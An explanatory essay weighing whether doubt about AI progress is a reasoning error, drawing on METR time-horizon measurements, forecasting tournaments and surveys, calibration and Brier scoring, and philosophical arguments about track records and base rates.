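# Is scepticism about AI progress a reasoning error? The arguments from track records, trends and past capability jumps

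## What the two sides claim, and when doubt counts as an error

Scepticism about AI progress is the view that artificial intelligence will improve more slowly, level off sooner or matter less than its developers and many forecasters expect. Here, a doubter is someone who holds this view, and a proponent is someone who expects rapid progress to continue. These labels describe positions on particular claims, so the same person can be a doubter about one claim and a proponent about another. AI progress has exceeded doubters' expectations several times in recent years, and critics now often say that doubters keep making the same mistake of focusing on what AI systems get wrong today without accounting for how fast the systems improve. Many doubters reply that the mistake is on the other side, among people who extrapolate a trend too far or mistake a high test score for a general ability.

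Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accused doubters of misunderstanding exponential growth in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He argued that commentators see an AI system make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never program as well as a person does. He compared this with the early weeks of Covid-19, when many officials and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility because case counts were still small, although they were growing exponentially. People do misjudge this kind of growth. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* points out that ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger. Kucharski suspects that people who dislike imagining such growth also dislike remembering that they failed to imagine it. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a think-tank essay on the proponents'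 side, calls the AI version of this error "exponential blindness".

Doubters often reply that the current method has a limit, however fast progress has been so far. Newport made this case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence (a system far more capable than the most capable humans) because scaling up large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not be nearly enough. Newport and Schrittwieser could both be right, since AI could keep improving at its present pace for two more years, with commentators underestimating it throughout, and still stop short of superintelligence.

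### Five claims that pass as scepticism

Much of the quarrel comes from running together claims that need different evidence:

- AI cannot do X now.
- AI will not do X by a given date.
- The present method will never do X.
- Progress will slow.
- Progress will not change the economy much.

Doubts about what AI can do now are the easiest to check, but they also go out of date the fastest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is good grounds for saying that AI cannot do this kind of work now, but it gives little support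 to a forecast for 2028. For research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work on their own, rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, so a claim that AI cannot do research needs to specify the kind of research.

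A sceptic can be wrong about when AI will reach a milestone and still be right to doubt other claims about it. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, put at 2.3% the chance that by 2025 an AI system would do well enough at the International Mathematical Olympiad to earn a gold medal. One did so in July 2025, as Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. That settled whether AI would reach this level by 2025, but not whether language models will hit a limit at some higher level, and it was almost no evidence about wages or economic growth.

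The claim that a method will never do something is harder to make precise, because one has to say what counts as part of the method. Proponents often quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" against him when a new model does well. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answers that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and that much of the recent advance probably came from attaching symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, to the models. If he is right, the new results barely affect his claim. But his defence depends on how much of each gain came from scale and how much from tools, and he says only that his answer is likely.

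Someone can expect a slowdown and still be a proponent on nearly everything else, because progress that slows from a very fast pace can still be fast. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. It still gives a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

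Doubts about the economy draw on different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania counts himself among those who consider AI a normal technology. He says they prefer to look at market indicators, while people who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to those who work in the industry. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the two camps, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree less about AI than about the history of technology, specifically what time frame suits a prediction and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. They also separate strong transformationalists, who think the upheaval is inevitable, from weak ones, who think it is only likely. Their reading fits the argument about the economy well but fits the narrower claims badly, since finding out whether a system writes working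 code doesn't require any view of history.

### Being wrong and reasoning badly

A belief is a reasoning error if the evidence available at the time supported it poorly, whether or not it came true. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is not proved wrong when it happens, because such events should happen one time in ten. A poorly supported prediction can also come true by luck. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, in the 1900s, extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. If AI did set off runaway progress in 2027, Adams's prediction would have been off by two years after more than a century, but coal output would still have been no reason to expect it.

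Forecasters therefore judge a set of predictions together. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten happens. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal 2.3%, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see an event with that probability happen about once in 43 questions. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each, and sees one of them happen, scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.09. Someone who gives all ten a 0% chance scores 0.10, which is barely worse, so a handful of questions can't show whether a doubter is careful or dogmatic.

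With so few outcomes to go on, one has to judge people by their reasons, but it is easy to slip back into judging by results. Earlier in November 2026, METR reported on AI development at Anthropic after four of its researchers spent eleven weeks there. They concluded that the pace was very roughly twice that of previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a major change of mind in response was probably wise, but that it "indicates you had previously made a mistake". A change of mind alone can't show that, because new evidence ought to move people and METR's investigation was new evidence.

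Zvi has a better argument. People inside the companies had been saying much the same for some time, and six weeks earlier the published documentation for Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. If those statements were credible, ignoring them was an error. It is hard to tell whether they were, because they came from people with a stake in the answer. Outsiders still can't check the figure properly because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report.

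### Where the numbers come from

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. If people had predicted that each of twenty earlier technologies would remake the economy within a decade, and three did, the base rate would be 15%.

The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster picks for comparison, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice. Williams notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, so a forecaster who compares AI with them will expect gradual change. One who compares next year's AI models with those of the past six years will expect another steep rise.

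Forecasters take the outside view when they reason from similar past cases, and the inside view when they reason from a model of the case itself. Williams's first reason for doubt, that "crazy things rarely happen", takes the outside view. The prediction that progress will slow once reinforcement learning uses enough of the computing budget is an inside view, because it depends on an account of what drives the gains.

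One measurement that comes up constantly in the dispute is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the length at which a model's success drops to the stated rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, which has a horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. These hours are how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner.

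The research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, likens it to an IQ score and cites a rule of thumb that about five points of ECI went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. By that rule, a model ten points ahead of another could handle tasks about four times as long.

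Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, tried to predict the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra thought the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours. A month later, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, her forecasts already felt much too conservative. It's hard to find a reasoning error in this, since she started from a measured trend and adjusted it for a stated reason. The "again" in her title is more troubling, because one miss is weak evidence, but a forecaster who always has to revise upwards could have raised the forecast beforehand.

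### The same charge against the proponents

Proponents differ among themselves about as much as doubters do. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said publicly in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones, which quotes both, reports that most people who fear such outcomes expect them to be years away.

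Doubters say that forecasts of this kind also rest on a reasoning error. Marcus objects to the extrapolation, because nobody knows whether the curves will keep going. As early as May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that people were wrong to take METR's first time-horizon study as confirmation of AGI within five years, because the study had little to do with AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

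The other is mistaking a test for an ability. Marcus notes that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reviews the differences METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: every task can be scored automatically, no other agents take part, and mistakes are penalised in few of the tasks. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a model that fails at tidy hour-long tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones, but it is fair to warn against treating hours on the chart as hours of a working day.

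Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that AI completes real research tasks with 80% success when they would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Time horizons projected from capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because an expert in a field works much faster than the generally skilled programmers who set its task times. That would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Naam says the forecasters built their models before any real-world data existed, and in many cases predicted very well. On his account, the charts are wrong but were reasonable to draw, and the error would be trusting them now that better data exist.

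### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams has developed a form of scepticism that concedes most of the points on which earlier sceptics were proved wrong. He starts with what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", which holds that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. He says each of these predictions combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale.

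"Responsible AI scepticism" accepts the direction of AI progress but doubts its speed and scale. Its holders expect slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and a more gradual change in how people live. They do not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that the systems have or are clearly about to have, confidently predict that deep learning will stop making progress, or suppose that human thought has some mysterious ingredient that machines could never copy. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Séb Krier among them. He concedes that he knows of no knockdown argument for the position, so its holders must allow that the people they doubt could be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

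It would be hard to show from the evidence of late 2026 that this position is a reasoning error, partly because it is harder to test than the older kinds of doubt. An Olympiad medal could count against a forecast that gave it a low probability by 2025, but "slower than the proponents expect" is compatible with many futures until someone attaches dates and probabilities to it. Kucharski's advice from the pandemic was to write predictions down and compare them with what happened. A responsible sceptic could follow it by stating, for instance, how likely it is that AI agents will do most of the work of building new models by the end of 2028.

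## How well forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2021, several groups have made forecasts about AI with specific dates and numbers, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasters underestimated progress, though by how much depends on who was forecasting and what they were forecasting. Some well-known predictions failed because they overestimated progress.

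### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and shorter-term developments in AI, climate technology and weapons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages over four months and rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that helped others forecast better. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

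FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
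|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts gave these results higher probabilities. The difference can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which here is the experts' probability for an outcome divided by the other group's. For MATH the ratio is 21.4 ÷ 9.3, or 2.3, and for the other three results it is 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be the product of these, about 65. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

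But the results weren't independent. Better language models pushed up all four, so anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would tend to underestimate all four. At the extreme, suppose the Olympiad medal could only happen if the three test scores did too. The probability each group gave to all four results is then just the probability it gave to the medal, and the ratio falls to 3.7. The evidence favours the experts either way, but it could be closer to luck on a single question than to success on four separate ones.

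These forecasters don't seem to simply distrust new technology, since both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps superforecasters expect less change than specialists do from any technology, which made them less accurate than specialists on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

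Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that such algorithms do well when questions concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that don't happen, as many of these did. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend. FRI also found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores give little reason to trust one person's view of the year 2100 over another's.

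The low forecast for the Olympiad in October 2022 is fairly easy to defend, because no system had yet come close to a medal, but the low forecast for MATH is harder to defend. In the summer of 2022 Google published Minerva, a language model that raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the superforecasters' early forecasts, from around the same time, gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant said the jump was a warning not to underestimate again. A forecast of 9.3% for the eventual score, months after such a large rise, looks more like an error than bad luck.

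### Steinhardt's contest

The participant took the warning from a contest that Steinhardt started in August 2021. His research group had created MATH, and he commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. They had given scores this high a very low probability on both benchmarks.

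Progress on a video-recognition test was somewhat faster than the forecasters expected. But even in this contest, they somewhat overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which measures whether an image classifier can cope with pictures altered to fool it.

Steinhardt's own expectations had been even lower. He had found the contest's 2025 forecast for MATH, a little over 50%, surprisingly bold, but Minerva reached that score three years early. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he suspects that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the paid forecasters, though he had no written predictions to confirm this.

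Some circumstances partly excuse the miss. Google's result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, apparently by coincidence, and if it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better for that year. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider range would have prevented his miss on MMLU, but that it very likely wouldn't have prevented the one on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without any such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

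Forecasters in 2021 would have found it hard to foresee Minerva, but they could have known that scores on a new test can jump, and given wider ranges. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. If the forecasters made a reasoning error, it was more in their narrow ranges than in their central guesses.

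Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. On 30 June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he expected. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range, even though they had a month more information than he did. Steinhardt ranks himself equal with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

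That ranking is rough because it rests on only two benchmarks, he was grading himself, and the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he had to compare its participants with later Metaculus forecasts. His explanation for why experts now looked better is still persuasive. The year before, he had been thinking of remarks in hallway conversations, but this time experts had written down numbers, with a small reward for being right.

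### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress that year. The 421 respondents were far from sceptical. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Several starting scores rose partway through the survey, when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

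| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths with checkable answers) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
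| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. The FrontierMath result was partly due to timing, because the median was well below the final score before o3 appeared and somewhat above it afterwards. The clear miss among the benchmarks was Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch concludes from the reasons some respondents gave that people had neglected to extend the existing trend and had overestimated AI companies' reluctance to publish a high score on hacking tests.

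Forecasts of revenue were further off. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, since the companies' combined revenue had already reached an annual rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error remains. Respondents overestimated public concern, however, expecting three times the actual level.

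The survey also invited people to give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it between 70% and 87% of the time, with an average of about 81%. This calibration looks very good, but only a little over a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and all the ranges for a benchmark are scored against the same outcome, so the figures amount to five tests of calibration rather than hundreds. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

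### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that she abandoned this forecast partly because of a new estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That was still below her median, but the model had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. With ten months left, she now guessed that the longest time horizon would be more than 100 hours by December. METR's tasks were too few and too easy to measure a time horizon that long, so it may never be possible to score her January forecast precisely.

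She had also forecast ten milestones in pairs, giving the easier task in each pair about an 80% chance in 2026 and the harder one 20%. In mid-August she graded them with a lot of help from two AI models, and published the results in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had beaten Pokémon games and solved every problem at that year's Olympiad, both on the easier list. They had probably also made a passable simple video game. None could plan a 100-guest wedding, and it was unclear whether any could plan a child's birthday party. On the harder list, only a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal was arguably within reach, because AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions but might not have been able to write up the work.

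Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with maths furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. But her probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would happen by the end of December, and the count in August was consistent with that, so her grades don't show poor calibration. She adds that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI, and that people she respects told her in January that her forecasts were somewhat too bullish.

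FRI has also run a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with results. He reports that he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so the panel's members did worse despite having more recent information.

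The panel underestimated progress on other questions too. Todd forecast that AI systems would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, which was again above the panel's average. They reached 53% a year before that date. Most members expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

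Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though formally validating the proof may take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

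Todd's explanation for his other misses is more useful than his score. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the evidence he had. His other mistake was a reasoning error, because he read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. If steady progress multiplies low scores by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both double the score, and a rise from 10% to 12% is a much smaller one. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

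Superforecasters have not always been the most conservative group. When the panel forecast when AI would beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, FRI's own test of forecasting, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI later reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters, though not yet beaten them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection in *Not So Fast* is sound: the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company had already reported in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many superforecasters who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little, because the test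 has many questions about weather, sports and financial data.

### Predictions that came too early

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. In his view, a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That standard is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as promised. The anonymous tracker AI Forecast Ledger (2026) is harsher. Of the five prominent public predictions it has settled, it marks four as missed, though it selects the most attention-grabbing ones.

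The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd, citing an update from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, says that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after roughly 27 to 34 months. It still did better than most forecasts, and its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

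*AI 2027* described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, so events lagging behind it should not count as an ordinary miss. When a forecaster thinks progress could be a little faster than expected or much slower, the most likely date for a milestone is earlier than the median date, by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. Events should then happen later than in the scenario more often than not.

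Forecasts of AGI have moved both ways. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, expected dates came closer after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, moved away during 2025, and came closer again in early 2026. Over a longer period, they have mostly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, says that Metaculus forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five. It also cites surveys of AI researchers, taken only a year apart, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. None of these dates has arrived, so the changes show only that forecasters revised their views, which is weaker evidence than a score. The move to later dates in 2025 is evidence against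 the idea that every revision goes the same way.

An older survey did much better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT arrived, when machines had started writing school essays but still couldn't fold laundry, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the estimates "just right" overall, neither too fast nor too slow.

### Where the underestimates fall

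Forecasters' large underestimates were mostly on tests with checkable answers, mainly maths, exams and code, and on the companies' revenue. They came closer, or erred the other way, on resistance to trick images, planning events, public concern and jobs. Someone who generally expected AI to disappoint could have done badly on the first group and reasonably well on the second.

The worst benchmark misses came in 2021 and 2022, when forecasters had few results from large language models. People who followed the field closely often made good one-year forecasts for 2023 and 2025. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 still surprised most of them, so familiarity with AI reduced forecasting errors but did not eliminate them.

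It is harder to say whether the better forecasters reasoned better. During a period of fast progress, people who always expect fast progress will score well whether or not they have good reasons, and the AI Digest recruited mostly from such people. Within its survey, however, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, though they tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance.

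## Whether past mistakes discredit present doubts

Most people who put numbers on AI progress in recent years expected too little of it, and proponents often cite such misses as a reason to distrust anyone who doubts AI now. This track-record argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Most past doubts about what AI would achieve turned out to be wrong.
- Today's doubt is comparable to those past doubts.
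- Therefore today's doubt is probably wrong too.

People can use the argument from sceptics' past mistakes without understanding AI, which is part of its appeal. It gives a reason to bet against today's doubt but doesn't explain why that doubt is mistaken.

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar argument, the pessimistic induction, which holds that most successful theories of the past were false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. Like the track-record argument, it applies a group's failure rate to the next member without examining that member. The argument draws on a 1981 list by Larry Laudan of theories that were successful in their day but that scientists later gave up, such as the phlogiston theory of burning and the theory that light travels through an ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory that still seems right about what exists,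 one could find half a dozen that don't.

Some objections to it also carry over. Marc Lange pointed out in 2002 that a few fields that keep replacing their theories could supply most of the failures, even if most theories held at any one time are true. Similarly, a doubter who announces a new limit after every new AI model will soon have a long list of failures, while someone who doubted one thing and was right adds only one success.

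### When the argument works

The simplest model of the argument is Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* out of *n* comparable doubts have failed, the rule puts the probability that the next one will fail at (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If 8 out of 10 failed, that is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. The rule starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, so a short record never produces certainty, and even ten failures out of ten give a probability of 92%.

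The rule also assumes that nothing known about the new doubt sets it apart from the old ones. Where that is true, ignoring the record is a reasoning error. Suppose someone predicts that the next model will still make some simple mistake, and 8 of the last 10 such predictions were wrong. They need a reason to think this case is different, and "the problem looks hard" is not enough if the earlier problems looked just as hard.

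A doubter should start from the track record, but specific evidence can outweigh it if it is strong enough. If the record implies a 75% chance that the doubter is wrong, the odds are 3 to 1 against the doubter. Evidence that is four times as likely if the doubter is right as if the doubter is wrong would change those odds to 3 to 4, lowering the chance that the doubter is wrong to 43%.

### Lists that contain only failures

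Calculating a failure rate requires knowing the total number of doubts. If 40 doubts failed, the rate would be 80% out of 50 but only 10% out of 400. Someone looking for 40 failures could find them in either case, so a list of 40 is almost no evidence about which rate is right.

Collections of proponents' failed predictions have the same problem. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for a forecast that came true. Its verdicts can also be strict. It marks the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" as falsified in 2023, although Vinge wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if it arrived after 2030.

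Some people who make one-sided lists are open about it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the failures of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of disaster from AI. Its author explains that newcomers to the forum already knew about his successes but tended not to know about his mistakes. That is a good reason to publish the list, and it could correct the impression of a reader who had heard only praise, but readers can't work out a failure rate from a list of failures alone.

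A fairer method is to choose the forecasters before looking at how they did. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu, a programmer who writes long reviews of technical claims, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to check. Luu found that they were generally wrong, both in their predictions and in their reasoning. Famous futurists may well make bolder claims than other people, but they were not put on the list for having failed.

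### Failures with a common cause

Failures that share a cause, as with the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. A standard statistical formula converts *n* related cases into an equivalent number of independent ones: *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two cases. If *r* is 0, one failure is no guide to the others beyond the overall failure rate, and if *r* is 1, they all fail or succeed together. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ 5.5), and a hundred carry as much as slightly fewer than two.

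A rough shortcut is to put the smaller number into Laplace's rule. Eight failures out of ten then become about 1.5 out of 1.8, and the chance that the next doubt fails drops from 75% to 64%.

Real doubts often share a source. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) describes email exchanges about whether larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson says that, on the whole, Steven Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. If four people doubt a technology because of the same blunders and a larger model no longer makes them, all four will be wrong at once.

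Because the old failures had a common cause, they count for less against a new doubt that doesn't depend on that cause, such as a doubt about whether companies will find AI profitable. They are more relevant to someone who says in 2026 that larger models will keep making today's mistakes, because that person is relying on much the same assumption that failed after 2022.

### Claims that can only fail

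A claim that AI will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed, because AI might still do it later. Suppose people make 100 such claims and AI systems refute 30 of them within ten years. This establishes only that at least 30% of the claims were wrong. Yet the record of settled claims is 30 failures out of 30, because the other 70 can't be counted as successes even if they hold forever.

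Claims with a distant date have a milder version of this problem. If someone said in 2024 that AI wouldn't do a certain job before 2030, they could be proved wrong by 2026 but not proved right until 2030. Anyone who checks such claims early will therefore overestimate how often they fail.

The bias is in the opposite direction for optimists. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge claimed in 1983 that a technological singularity, a point beyond which machines transform human life, was inevitable. He was more certain of this than of any account of how it would happen. Such a prediction could come true, but it can never be proved wrong because it has no date.

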